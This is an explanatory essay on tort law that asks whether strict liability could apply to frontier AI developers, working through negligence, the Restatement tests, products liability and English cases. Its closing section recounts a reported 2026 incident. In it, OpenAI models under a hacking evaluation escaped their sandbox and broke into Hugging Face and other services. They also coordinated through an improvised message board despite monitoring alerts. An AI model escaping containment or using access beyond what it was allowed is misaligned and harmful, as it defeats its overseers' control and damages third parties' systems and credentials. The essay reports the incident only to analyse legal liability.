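# Strict Liability for New Harms: How Much Danger Must Be Shown, and Whether AI Products Could Bear the Cost

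## Strict liability, negligence and the argument about new harms

Strict liability is a rule in tort law that makes whoever causes a harm pay for it, even if they took all reasonable care. Tort law covers civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which an injured person can sue. The usual rule in tort is negligence, under which the injured person wins only by showing that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies to a short list of exceptions, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals.

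Several legal scholars and AI safety organizations want to add building the most capable AI models to that list. One objection is that judges and legislators will extend strict liability to a new activity only on strong proof that it is very dangerous, and nobody has given them such proof about AI. This prediction has to cover both groups because both make tort law. US tort law is mostly state law that judges built up case by case, but state legislatures and Congress also change it by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

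### One accident under two rules

On June 10, 1895, nineteen-year-old Annie Harten was walking on a public road near Irvington, New York, while two contractors cleared trees from rough land beside it. They exploded dynamite under the roots of a large elm. The blast threw a section of the stump 412 feet, over a strip of woodland and onto the road, where it hit her. She died within a few hours. Her mother, Mary Sullivan, sued the contractors and the landowner, and the New York Court of Appeals ruled in her favor in *Sullivan v. Dunham* (1900).

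Under negligence, she would have had to prove four things. The first is duty, that the blasters owed people on the road reasonable care, which few would dispute. The second is breach, that they fell short of that care. The third is causation, both that her daughter would have lived but for the breach and that the link between breach and death was direct enough that the blasters could reasonably have anticipated it. The fourth is damage, an injury that the law recognizes.

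A claim like hers can fail on breach. A witness at the first trial testified that he had told Harten and a friend that a blast was coming and that they should walk on down the road, since they had "lots of time". The defendants said he gave this warning ten minutes before the explosion, and they also wanted to prove that there had been shouts of "fire". In a negligence trial they could have offered all this as evidence of care, along with any defense of the charge's size and placement. If the jury had believed them, the mother would have recovered nothing.

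None of it helped the blasters. The complaint accused them of carelessness, but the trial judge told the jury that Sullivan did not have to prove it. She had to show only that their blast threw the wood and that the wood killed her daughter. The Court of Appeals agreed, holding the defendants liable "regardless of the care they may have used in doing the work", and no court ever decided whether they had blasted carefully.

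A strictly liable defendant can still win. Justice Willard Bartlett, who reviewed the first trial in 1896, accepted that blasters must pay "no matter how carefully" they work, but he ordered a new trial because the trial judge had excluded evidence that Harten knew of the danger and stayed near it. A defendant can also dispute causation. In 1962 contractors building a tunnel in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage. The garage owner and a customer whose car was inside sued without trying to prove negligence. At the time, New York let blasting victims recover without such proof only if debris physically struck their property, not if vibration alone caused the damage. The New York Court of Appeals abolished that distinction in *Spano v. Perini Corp* (1969) because the old rule let a blaster escape liability by showing reasonable care. The case still went back to a lower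 court to decide what had caused the damage, since the defendants' expert had blamed poor maintenance and the building's age.

The two judgments rest on different reasons. In 1900 the judges treated the flying stump as a trespass, a direct physical invasion of someone's rights, and said little about how risky blasting is. By 1969 the reason was that blasting carries a substantial risk however careful the blaster is. The view that proof of danger persuades courts matches the later reasoning, but the result for a person hit by debris was already the same under the earlier reasoning.

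Strict liability also gives people a reason to do less of a risky activity, as well as to do it carefully. *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It* (Weil, 2024), an essay by a law professor who supports strict liability for advanced AI, uses the example of running someone over with an SUV. In a negligence case, a court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver needed so large a vehicle. Lawyers and economists call the amount of a risky activity its activity level, as distinct from the care taken each time. A strictly liable driver would pay for every injury that driving caused, and so would have a reason to drive less. Weil expects negligence to have the same limitation with AI. A developer that runs all the customary tests before releasing a model would probably escape a negligence claim, even if the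 mistake was releasing such a model at all.

### Defective products and the size of an award

Products liability is a separate body of law for commercial sellers. To recover, a claimant must show that the defendant sold the product and was in the business of selling such things, that the product was defective when it was sold, and that the defect caused an injury. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the seller was careless, and bystanders can sue as well as buyers. Mary Sullivan might have had a products liability claim against the maker of the dynamite, but only if the dynamite itself was faulty.

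According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), American courts began adopting strict products liability in the 1960s, which made it substantially easier for injured people to recover damages, but many states enacted limits on recovery from the 1980s on. The rule can be less strict in practice, because proving a defect often comes close to proving that the maker should have done better. Critics of strict liability for AI emphasize this point.

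As of 2026, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a study by a Yale law professor who gives negligence a qualified defense. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Even if AI models count as products, product liability depends on a sale or commercial distribution, so it would not cover harm from a model that its developer uses only internally or one that a thief copies. Negligence also has gaps. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim, because the law imposes a duty of care against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances.

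Under either strict liability or negligence, a successful claimant receives compensatory damages, money meant to make up for the harm. In the Brooklyn explosion case, the trial court set these at about $4,400 for the garage and $329 for the car. Compensation can also cover pain and suffering, which is harder to measure. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter egregious conduct. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explains that current law requires malice or recklessness before a jury may award punitive damages, and that the US Constitution limits their size relative to the compensation. A blaster who took every precaution would therefore owe Annie Harten's family only compensation.

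### The argument that lawmakers will not extend the rule

The case against expecting strict liability for AI runs as follows:

1. Strict liability is an exception. Negligence is the normal rule.
2. Courts and legislatures make the exception only for activities that someone has shown, to their satisfaction, to be very dangerous.
3. Nobody has shown them, to that standard, that AI could cause a catastrophe.
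4. So they are unlikely to make AI developers strictly liable.

The claim that strict liability is exceptional is the easiest of these to support. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), perhaps the best-known American negligence case, the New York Court of Appeals mentioned *Sullivan v. Dunham* among "rare exceptions, survivals for the most part of ancient forms of liability". The exceptions have not since merged into a general principle. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons 2009) examines the strict liability chapter of the American Law Institute's influential summary of tort law. The chapter covers abnormally dangerous activities, straying livestock, wild animals and unusually dangerous domestic ones, and its drafters concede that no single rule unites them. In the United States, even great danger may not be enough, because courts also ask whether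 an activity is uncommon. Shavell (2018), who surveyed foreign law as well, found that no other country limits strict liability in this way and that very few activities clearly pass the test.

Abungu and a co-author (2024) give the clearest statement of the whole argument in *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider...*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write. They find two features common to the activities that US courts already treat as abnormally dangerous, such as blasting. People have already seen the harm these activities can do, and experts and the public agree about the risks. They add that the English judges who developed the parent doctrine in the Victorian period had lived through the disasters in question. Abungu and the co-author think advanced AI has neither feature, because it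 has caused no global catastrophe and experts disagree about whether it could. They also point out that a blaster typically imposes risk on others for private gain, while AI could bring large benefits to society.

Abungu and a co-author write that AI carries "significant global catastrophic risk", but they doubt that the case for strict liability will persuade people with the power to change the law. They give strict liability for highly capable AI less than a 15% chance of success, and argue that advocates should spend their effort on proposals with a better than 40% chance. They would prefer a fault-based rule with the burden of proof reversed, so that the developer must show that it was careful.

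The 15% estimate is a judgment from 2024, and the authors show no calculation behind it. They give equal weight to the lack of agreement about danger and to economic and national security pressure, above all the race between the United States and China. That pressure would remain even if everyone came to agree about the risk. As evidence they cite the European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive, then still pending, which kept a modified fault standard although the European Parliament and consumer groups had asked for strict liability. They also say the chances are very low unless harmful events occur. Many of the chatbot lawsuits that Ramakrishnan lists, several of them about suicides, came after the essay, from August 2025 on. Those harms are terrible, but they are not the catastrophes the authors had in mind, and it is not clear that they would move lawmakers.

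The essay cites Weil as conceding that AI is very unlikely to fit the legal definition of an abnormally dangerous activity, but Weil replied that this misstated his view. He thinks the available evidence supports strict liability for training and deploying advanced models. He concedes only that a court applying existing doctrine mechanically would probably not impose it, and that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation". Both sides agree that the risk is serious and that present law does not readily cover it, but they disagree about whether judges can be persuaded to extend the law.

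The argument is weakest in its claim that lawmakers impose strict liability only for proven danger. If they sometimes impose it for other reasons, doubt about AI's danger does not settle the matter. A reader commenting on the essay suggested one such reason, that AI companies are best placed to bear the losses and spread them through prices. Abungu answered that he had not seen strict liability applied anywhere on that rationale. But the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have given much the same rationale for products liability, since a business can often bear or insure against a loss better than the consumer it injures. Abungu and his co-author could reply that products liability is no exception to their pattern, because they regard it as strict in name only, with proof of a defect being "essentially" proof of fault. However, the more narrowly they define true strict liability,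 the fewer cases they have from which to infer what lawmakers require.

### Losses larger than the company

Even if a court or legislature imposed strict liability on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, those developers might be unable to pay. A liability charge can take forms such as a damages award, an insurance premium, a fee or a tax. Could any of these cover a loss greater than everything the developer owns?

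Weil's example is an AI system that kills a million people. US regulators value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, the figure Filan uses in the interview, so the deaths alone would come to about $10 trillion. Weil notes that court awards for deaths tend to be somewhat lower, but they would still far exceed the roughly $10 billion he gives as the usual ceiling on existing insurance policies. The developer would go bankrupt, and most of the victims' families would collect little. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. A company can lose no more than it has, so even before any accident, it has no financial reason to make a possible disaster less severe if the smaller disaster would still bankrupt it. Nobody could sue at all after a disaster that caused human extinction or destroyed the courts.

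Weil would therefore make developers pay earlier, through punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI system does a modest amount of harm that the developer can pay for but could plausibly have caused a catastrophe. This would also require a change in the law, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and a developer can run such a risk without either. Abungu doubted that companies would have the money in any case. In a comment under the essay, he wrote that they can pass the risk on to their customers, but asked whether the charges would have to be "unusually high" to guard against bankruptcy.

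## What a court must be shown before it imposes strict liability

American judges deciding whether a new activity carries strict liability usually start from a Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, which is not binding until a court adopts it. The Institute has published three definitions of the activities that carry strict liability because of their danger, in 1938, 1977 and 2010. *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (Boston, 1999) traces the first two through their drafts and examines how judges applied the second in roughly 100 decisions. The results support only part of the argument about new harms. Courts do turn down most requests to extend strict liability, but seldom for lack of proof that the activity is dangerous.

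### Six factors, then two requirements

The 1977 Restatement, in its section 520, lists six factors for a court to weigh:

1. whether the activity carries a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings
2. whether that harm is likely to be great
3. whether reasonable care would fail to eliminate the risk
4. how uncommon the activity is
5. whether it is out of place where the defendant carries it on
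6. whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

William Prosser, the law professor who drafted the list, first tried to write a definition with fixed requirements, but gave up because he could not find one that covered both "the use of atomic energy and a water tank in the wrong place". Under his official comment, a court must consider all six factors. No single one is indispensable, but strict liability will ordinarily need several. Prosser told the Institute in 1964 that he did not like the result because it was so indefinite.

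The first two factors trade off against each other. As Boston reads the comments, a small chance of a very great harm can qualify, as at a nuclear plant, and so can a larger chance of a lesser injury, as at a fireworks display. Economists would compare these risks by expected harm, the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost. In an example from Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), a 3% chance of a $100,000 accident has an expected harm of $3,000. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $30 million accident has the same expected harm. The Restatements set no threshold, and judges rarely calculate expected harm. On this reading, someone worried about a rare catastrophe does not have to show that it is probable.

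None of the six factors refers to earlier accidents. Prosser wanted to require that the location be unsuitable, but his advisers talked him out of it by pointing out that nuclear fission is dangerous anywhere. They considered that known physical hazard enough, and the Institute debated the draft fifteen years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Section 20 of the 2010 Restatement replaced the list with two requirements. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" that remains "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors", and it must not be in common usage. Again, neither requirement mentions past accidents. The word "foreseeable" does require some evidence, though not much, that somebody could have seen the danger coming. In *T&E Industries v. Safety Light Corp.* (1991), a company had dumped radium waste on a city lot early in the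 twentieth century. The New Jersey Supreme Court considered whether the company could be strictly liable for dangers that people did not yet understand, but avoided the question by inferring that the company should have known about the danger.

The newer test also drops a factor that had been controversial from the start, the activity's value to the community. At the 1964 meeting, one professor warned that it could become "the lever for destroying the whole purpose" of strict liability. Another, Page Keeton, argued that the rule is meant to make useful enterprises pay for the injuries they cause. Prosser replied that he would happily drop the factor but could not because of the cases, and a motion to delete it failed. Boston found that the factor almost never decided a case afterwards.

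Abungu and his co-author argue that a blaster imposes risk for private gain, while AI could benefit everyone. Under the 2010 test, great social value is not in itself a reason to refuse strict liability, and how widely people share the benefits counts only indirectly. Simons, working from a 2005 draft of the new Restatement, quotes a comment that strict liability appeals more when outsiders bear the risks and a few people take the benefits. He points out that an activity can be extremely valuable even if only a few people benefit.

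For many activities, the harder requirement is showing that the activity is not in common usage. The 1938 Restatement defined common usage as what "the great mass of mankind" or many people in the community do, with driving as its example. It allowed for change by describing a vehicle too heavy to control safely, and likely to crush the water and gas mains under the road, as "not as yet" a usual means of transport, so driving one carried strict liability. The newest Restatement defines common usage more broadly. Even a single gas company can be engaged in a common activity, because its pipes reach most buildings in town. According to Shavell, courts have also treated running a dam, irrigating crops, spraying pesticides and displaying fireworks as common, although other courts have called some of these activities uncommon.

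The 2005 drafters defended the requirement that the activity be uncommon partly by arguing that people accept familiar risks and fear new ones. They added that once an activity has moved "beyond its initial stages" and become normal, there is less reason to doubt that it is acceptable. This creates a timing problem for anyone who wants strict liability for a new activity, because the activity is easiest to call uncommon when few people do it, which is also when there is the least evidence of harm. By the time there is a long record of accidents, a court may decide that the activity has become common and that negligence should govern it.

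### How judges decide that something is dangerous

The judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, because it is a question of law. Judges therefore feel free to rely on general knowledge as well as the trial evidence. Boston found that most of them discuss the danger in a few conclusory sentences.

Fireworks cases show how loose the standard for proving danger can be. In 1991 the Washington Supreme Court imposed strict liability for setting off fireworks near a crowd, holding that this carries a high risk of serious injury no matter how careful the operator is. The court cited no trial evidence for the size of the risk, but it noted that the state required display operators to carry at least $1 million in insurance or bonds. In 1998 an Illinois appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about much the same activity.

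The same Washington court had been just as confident in *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972). A trailer full of gasoline broke away from its truck and rolled down a hill onto a highway, where the gasoline spilled. A motorist drove into the spill and died in the fire. The court held that hauling thousands of gallons of gasoline at freeway speed is abnormally dangerous, relying largely on common knowledge about gasoline.

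Some courts examine the evidence more carefully. In a 1977 crop-dusting case, the Washington court drew on a chemistry treatise, scholarly articles and trial evidence before holding that nobody could stop the chemicals from drifting onto a neighbor's organic farm. The New Jersey Supreme Court used reports to Congress when it considered mercury waste. Also in 1977, New York's highest court declined to decide whether strict liability applied to a method of landfilling with pumped water and fill, because the record contained almost nothing about how likely damage was, how severe it would be, or what other methods would cost.

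The argument about new harms is right that a court must believe the activity is dangerous. Boston found no decision that imposed strict liability after rejecting either of the first two factors. The assumption that courts demand strong proof is weaker, because some do but others have relied on common sense. Common sense may not be enough for a new technology, however. A judge can take the danger of gasoline for granted because readers of the opinion already agree about it, which was Abungu and his co-author's point about agreement among experts and the public. If informed people disagree about a danger, a judge has no common knowledge to rely on and will probably want evidence.

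### Why most claims fail

Most claims in the survey failed because courts found that reasonable care could eliminate the risk. In the cases before 1938, injured people had won without proving negligence. Francis Bohlen, who drafted the first Restatement, changed the rule slightly by limiting strict liability to risks that the utmost care could not eliminate. He admitted in his early notes that, apart from blasting, only a few cases supported this limit. Prosser kept it but changed "utmost" to "reasonable" and made it one factor among six. Judges then went back to treating it as a requirement. According to Boston, a plaintiff seeking strict liability must now show that negligence cannot be proved.

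In an example from Shavell, a blasting firm can spend $1,000 on a safety barrier that reduces expected harm from $20,000 to $15,000. The firm is negligent if it doesn't build the barrier. Once it does, it has taken due care and would pay for the remaining $15,000 of expected harm only under strict liability. On a natural reading of both Restatements, the court should ask whether that remaining $15,000 is still an abnormally high risk. Many courts in the survey instead asked whether more care would have prevented the accident in front of them, which is a much easier test for the defendant to meet. The answer was nearly always yes, since some precaution would have prevented almost any accident.

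The leading case refusing to impose strict liability is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1990). A railroad tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic chemical, in the Chicago area, and the railroad that had to pay for the cleanup sued the manufacturer that had shipped it. The trial judge, as Sykes recounts, relied heavily on the six factors and held the manufacturer strictly liable. The federal appeals court reversed. Judge Richard Posner started from the premise that negligence is the normal rule and need not be replaced where care can prevent the accidents. Because acrylonitrile does not corrode a tank car's valves, he reasoned that someone had failed to maintain or inspect the car, and that the threat of a negligence suit was enough to deter such carelessness. He thought the danger of a spill from a well-kept car was negligible.

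Posner also worried about how far a ruling for the railroad would reach. Acrylonitrile ranked only fifty-third on a list of 125 hazardous materials that railroads carry in high volume, so shippers of everything else on the list would have become strictly liable too. He insisted that the law classifies activities rather than substances, so only the risk of moving acrylonitrile by rail through a city mattered, however toxic the chemical was.

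He accepted that strict liability, unlike negligence, gives a company a reason to relocate an activity, change it or do less of it. But he thought this advantage matters only where extra care would not prevent accidents. Shavell would disagree, because courts cannot observe every kind of care. A construction firm might keep an old crane if it expects that nobody could prove in court that it needed a new one. On Shavell's view, a judge who finds that care would have prevented an accident has not yet shown that negligence law will lead companies to take that care.

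Other courts have followed the same path as Posner, and their reasons show which evidence can hurt a claimant:

- In a 1991 California case, a driver pumped sulfuric acid into the wrong tank and released toxic gas. The injured man's own expert testified that acid is no danger if people handle it properly. The court held that this ruled out strict liability.
- The claimant in a Virginia case argued that leaking underground gasoline tanks are dangerous however careful the owner is. A federal court replied that the activity was storing gasoline, not leaking it. Otherwise a claimant could describe any careless act as one that no care could make safe, such as driving too fast.
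- Several courts have treated safety regulation as proof that care works. The more rules there are for handling hazardous waste, the more confident these judges are that someone who follows them will do no harm.
- In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court refused to treat the marketing of handguns as abnormally dangerous. The danger came from what other people did with the guns and not from selling them.

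The Illinois Courts' notes on jury instructions list *Indiana Harbor Belt* beside another refusal to impose strict liability, a 1989 case about the manufacture of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The judges in these cases did not doubt that gasoline, acid or a handgun can kill. In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, a 1984 gas-explosion case, Justice Pearson wrote that a high risk of great harm is not enough for strict liability. The majority accepted that some danger of leaks will always remain, but thought that care and regulation could bring it below what legally counts as a high risk.

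*Ely v. Cabot Oil & Gas* (2014) fits the argument about new harms better. Landowners in Pennsylvania blamed gas drilling with hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, for contaminating their water. Fracking was controversial and spreading fast, much like the technologies that people now want to bring under strict liability. The landowners lost because a federal court found their evidence too weak to show that the risks were abnormally high or that reasonable care could not control them. They had to prove that the danger remained even when drillers were careful, and a list of bad accidents would not have proved this unless it showed that careful drillers had them too.

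Boston concludes that the doctrine has come close to extinction. The survey used a large but nonrandom sample and ends in 1999, before the newest Restatement. Simons, writing ten years later, expected the new wording to change little and noted that blasting is the only activity that qualifies in some states. Still, courts do sometimes impose strict liability. Besides the Washington and New Jersey cases, a Florida court did so in 1975 for a spill from a reservoir that held billions of gallons of phosphate slime behind earthen walls, because the possible damage was enormous and even the best care might not keep the walls from failing. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), which Open Casebook reproduces, Maine's highest court adopted the 1977 test for the first time, more than a century after Annie Harten's death. The case concerned blasting, the oldest activity on the list.

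A court that doubts a negligence suit can succeed may also be pushed toward strict liability. If nobody can prove a lack of care and the court still refuses strict liability, the injured person may get nothing, and the court has in effect given the industry immunity. Boston thinks no modern court would want to grant that immunity openly. If that is right, someone arguing for strict liability should spend less effort on how terrible the worst case would be and more on why a negligence suit would fail.

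### When flying stopped being ultrahazardous

In 1938 Bohlen used aviation as one of his main examples of an activity that called for strict liability. He wrote that even the best-built airplane was "so incapable of complete control" that it might crash onto people and buildings below despite every precaution. Anyone who flew one should therefore pay for damage on the ground, even without proof of fault.

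In 1987 the Washington Supreme Court rejected strict liability for ground damage from aircraft, holding in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Co.* that the owner of property hit by a falling plane had to prove negligence. A dissenting judge objected that such a claimant may be a "wholly innocent, inactive homeowner into whose home an airplane suddenly crashes". The majority's view has become the usual one, and Shavell cites earlier research finding that negligence is the norm for ground damage. The newest Restatement concedes that flying now fails both of its requirements for strict liability, because flying is common and, when done carefully, poses no highly significant risk.

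This shift away from strict liability is some evidence for the argument about new harms, because it shows the law responding to a change in danger. But flying became common over the same decades in which it became safe, so it is hard to say how much of the shift was due to the safety record. Some states still hold airlines strictly liable to people on the ground, though not to their passengers. The drafters called the question of liability to people on the ground "difficult" and left it open because the homeowner has done nothing to contribute to the accident, which is true however often planes crash.

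Simons thinks this is a poor reason, because a driver who has a heart attack and hits a pedestrian is just as clearly the only active party, yet isn't strictly liable. Simons may be right, but the drafters took the idea seriously enough to keep strict liability available for an activity they no longer thought very dangerous.

### The English judges and the limits of proof

The American doctrine grew out of an English case about a reservoir, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Mill owners had hired contractors to build the reservoir, and its water broke into abandoned mine workings and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. The mill owners had to pay for the damage even though they had not known about the old workings and the arbitrator found that they had not been negligent.

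In the court below, Justice Blackburn reasoned that anyone who brings onto their land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at their own risk. His other examples were straying cattle, a leaking privy and the fumes from a chemical works. He thought he was describing existing law. The House of Lords agreed with him but confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which later judges took to mean unusual ones. Because the rule also covers a leaking privy, it does not rest on proof of catastrophic danger, though Abungu and his co-author may be right that dam disasters had made Victorian judges receptive to it.

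Later English judges narrowed the rule, even where the danger was greater. In *Read v J Lyons & Co* (1946), a shell exploded inside a wartime munitions factory and injured a government inspector, Norah Read. She lost because nothing had escaped from the factory onto anyone else's land and she could not show negligence. The House of Lords also declined to adopt a general principle of strict liability for especially dangerous activities, which would have brought English law closer to Bohlen's rule.

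In *Cambridge Water Co v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the House of Lords held that a tannery was not liable for polluting a water company's borehole because it could not reasonably have foreseen this kind of harm. The tannery, in the village of Sawston, had spilled a solvent that seeped through the ground. There had been tanneries in Sawston for over 350 years, and the tannery argued that its use of land was ordinary there. Lord Goff rejected that argument, calling the storage of chemicals in quantity an "almost classic case of non-natural use". Shavell points out that American law takes the opposite position, since common usage there protects a dangerous activity from strict liability.

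Lord Goff was unwilling to create a general rule of strict liability for high-risk operations. He thought Parliament should do this, because a statute can identify the activities it covers and set precise criteria, so that the people who carry them on know when they will be liable. More evidence of danger would not answer this objection, because a judge can accept that an activity is extremely dangerous and still think that a court is the wrong body to decide which activities the rule should cover.

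The Lords reconsidered the rule in *Transco v Stockport* (2003). A council's water pipe, which supplied a block of flats, had leaked for some time before anyone noticed. The water made an embankment collapse, which left a gas main unsupported. The gas company paid to secure the main and sued the council. It lost because piping water to flats is ordinary and not especially dangerous. Australia's highest court had abolished the rule, but the Lords kept it in a narrow form. Under Lord Bingham's test, the defendant must have done something unusual and should have recognized that an escape would be exceptionally dangerous, "however unlikely" it seemed. In England, a low probability of escape is therefore no defense if the possible harm is bad enough and somebody could have recognized it.

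### Strict liability for an exploding bottle

Products liability is the hardest case for the argument, because American judges created strict liability there without deciding that anything was extremely dangerous. Gladys Escola, a California waitress, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the California Supreme Court inferred that the bottler must have been careless and upheld her award. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win but thought the inference strained. He argued that it would be more honest to say that a manufacturer is liable for a defective product whether or not anyone was negligent.

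Traynor argued that a person hurt by a bottle has no way to investigate how the factory made it. He added that an injury can ruin that person, while the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers through the price. He also thought manufacturers were best placed to prevent defects. None of these reasons depends on soft drinks being abnormally dangerous, and Traynor did not suggest that they were.

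Traynor's view took nineteen years to become law. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a man was using a home workshop tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. Traynor, this time writing for the court, held the manufacturer strictly liable. He explained that the purpose was to put the cost of injuries from defective products on the manufacturers rather than on injured people who are powerless to protect themselves. Prosser soon wrote a similar rule into the second Restatement, and courts across the country adopted it. In the same years, Prosser was drafting his cautious list for dangerous activities. Boston contrasts the two projects and calls Prosser's position on products nearly revolutionary.

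Abungu and his co-author answer that products liability is strict only in name. That is fair for many claims about bad design or missing warnings, but not for the exploding bottle. Simons counts two situations in which the rule really is strict: manufacturing flaws and impurities in food. In both, the maker pays even if its quality control was as good as anyone could ask. The claimant must still prove a defect, but proof that one bottle was defective does not show whether bottling is a dangerous business.

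Traynor's reasons were not new. Bohlen built the first Restatement partly on cases that used them. In *Bridgeman-Russell Co. v. City of Duluth* (1924), a city water main burst and flooded a business. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that, even without negligence, the community that benefits from the water system should bear the loss, because it was "too heavy a burden upon one". In a 1931 case about stored dynamite, a federal appeals court reasoned that a business run for profit should bear such a loss, rather than a stranger whose only connection with the explosion was the injury. The city had to pay even though a water main, unlike dynamite, is not dangerous in the ordinary sense. The courts' reasoning is the loss-spreading rationale that Abungu had not seen any court apply.

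Missing evidence has also been a reason for strict liability. In the gasoline-trailer case, the court imposed it partly because the fire had destroyed any evidence of carelessness. The drafters of the newest Restatement thought this a weak argument, because negligence law already lets a jury infer carelessness from some accidents. Simons agrees, and argues that when evidence is missing, a court can shift the burden of proof to the defendant, which still lets a careful defendant win. This is close to the fault-based rule that Abungu and his co-author prefer.

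French judges went much further than American ones. In 1930 France's highest court held a department store liable after its delivery truck struck a young girl, although nobody could show that the driver had been careless. The ruling rests on a broad reading of the civil code, under which people are liable for harm caused by things in their control. According to Shavell, those things include elevators, gases, and even a board with a protruding nail, and strict liability is now more important in France than negligence. German judges, by contrast, leave nearly all strict liability to the legislature.

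### The version of the argument that survives

Courts have not always required proof of great danger before imposing strict liability. They have imposed it for burst water mains, defective bottles and delivery trucks because the victim could not prove fault, or because the defendant could bear the loss more easily. A court does not need evidence of a past catastrophe either, since both American tests and Lord Bingham's version of the English test allow strict liability for a harm that is unlikely but very severe.

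An American court deciding whether to add a new activity to the abnormally dangerous category will usually refuse unless the claimant persuades it that a high risk would remain even if everyone took reasonable care. Even then, the court can refuse because the activity has become common or because it would rather leave the matter to the legislature. The claimant may not need overwhelming proof that a disaster is coming, but even proof of a terrible danger is not enough if the judge thinks reasonable care would prevent it.

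Loss spreading is one of the reasons for products liability, but the newest Restatement rejects it as a reason for strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The drafters explained that the defendant may be a small business and the injured property owner may already have insurance. That would not convince someone suing a large AI company. Simons offers a better reason. Customers who pay a little more for a product are sharing the cost of something they use, but the victims of a dangerous activity are usually strangers to the business.

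He also suspects that judges accept strict liability more readily when it will not cost much. Flawed bottles and contaminated food are fairly rare, so holding their makers strictly liable changed less than it might seem. If he is right, arguing for one route to strict liability can weaken the argument for the other. A claimant has to emphasize how large the possible losses are to get into the abnormally dangerous category, but the larger they look, the less the case resembles those in which courts were willing to impose strict liability without proof of extreme danger.

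## Applying the abnormal danger test to AI models

No court appears to have decided whether building or running an AI model is an abnormally dangerous activity. In July, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, by the Duke law professor Porcaro (2026), said it was a matter of time before someone tried the claim. In November, *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), by the business law professor Deven Desai in The Conversation, still described it as something an attorney could try. The suits that have reached judges rest on other grounds. In one of the first, a mother blamed a Character.AI chatbot for her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her case in 2025, which Ramakrishnan takes as some evidence that such claimants can prove negligence. In January 2026, the company agreed to settle her case and four related ones.

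Both sides are therefore predicting what a judge would do. An accident in July 2026 makes their predictions easier to assess.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent had taken tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI said on July 21 that the models behind the agent were its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain models during testing.

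OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* explains that its staff had prompted them to look for possible attack paths and had lifted some of the restrictions that normally stop a model from "pursuing high-risk cyber activity". The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and notified law enforcement.

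OpenAI later disclosed that the agent had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). Still, Porcaro considered the reported data loss fairly benign. The agent had taken the answers to a standard test of hacking skill.

The facts that matter most for liability come from OpenAI's own technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized in August. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27 staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to agents using the message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face came weeks later. According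 to Porcaro, Reuters reported that OpenAI did not realize it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI and asked the court to impose strict liability.

### Which activity is dangerous

A claimant has to describe the activity without including the accident. In the case about leaking gasoline tanks, the federal court in Virginia insisted that the activity was storing gasoline, not leaking it. "Letting a hacking model escape" would fail for the same reason, because it includes the escape. Hugging Face would do better with a description such as "testing the hacking ability of frontier models with their restrictions lifted".

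The scholars who want to extend strict liability each define the activity differently. Weil names the training and deployment of frontier models. Porcaro names advanced language models that can break into computer systems. He would make the company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either. Desai draws on *Rylands v Fletcher*, the English reservoir case, and compares the escaped water to software that a company builds to stay in a sandbox and then loses control of. That analogy fits the Hugging Face facts very well, but an American judge would probably start from a Restatement instead.

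In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) applies the six factors of the 1977 Restatement to a much more ordinary example, a tool that used patient data to select people for extra medical care and favored white patients over Black patients. She concludes that, on balance, a court could call the tool abnormally dangerous. This may stretch the category too far. A biased ranking can do serious harm, but a developer can look for the bias by comparing results across races, and negligence law already requires developers to check for known faults.

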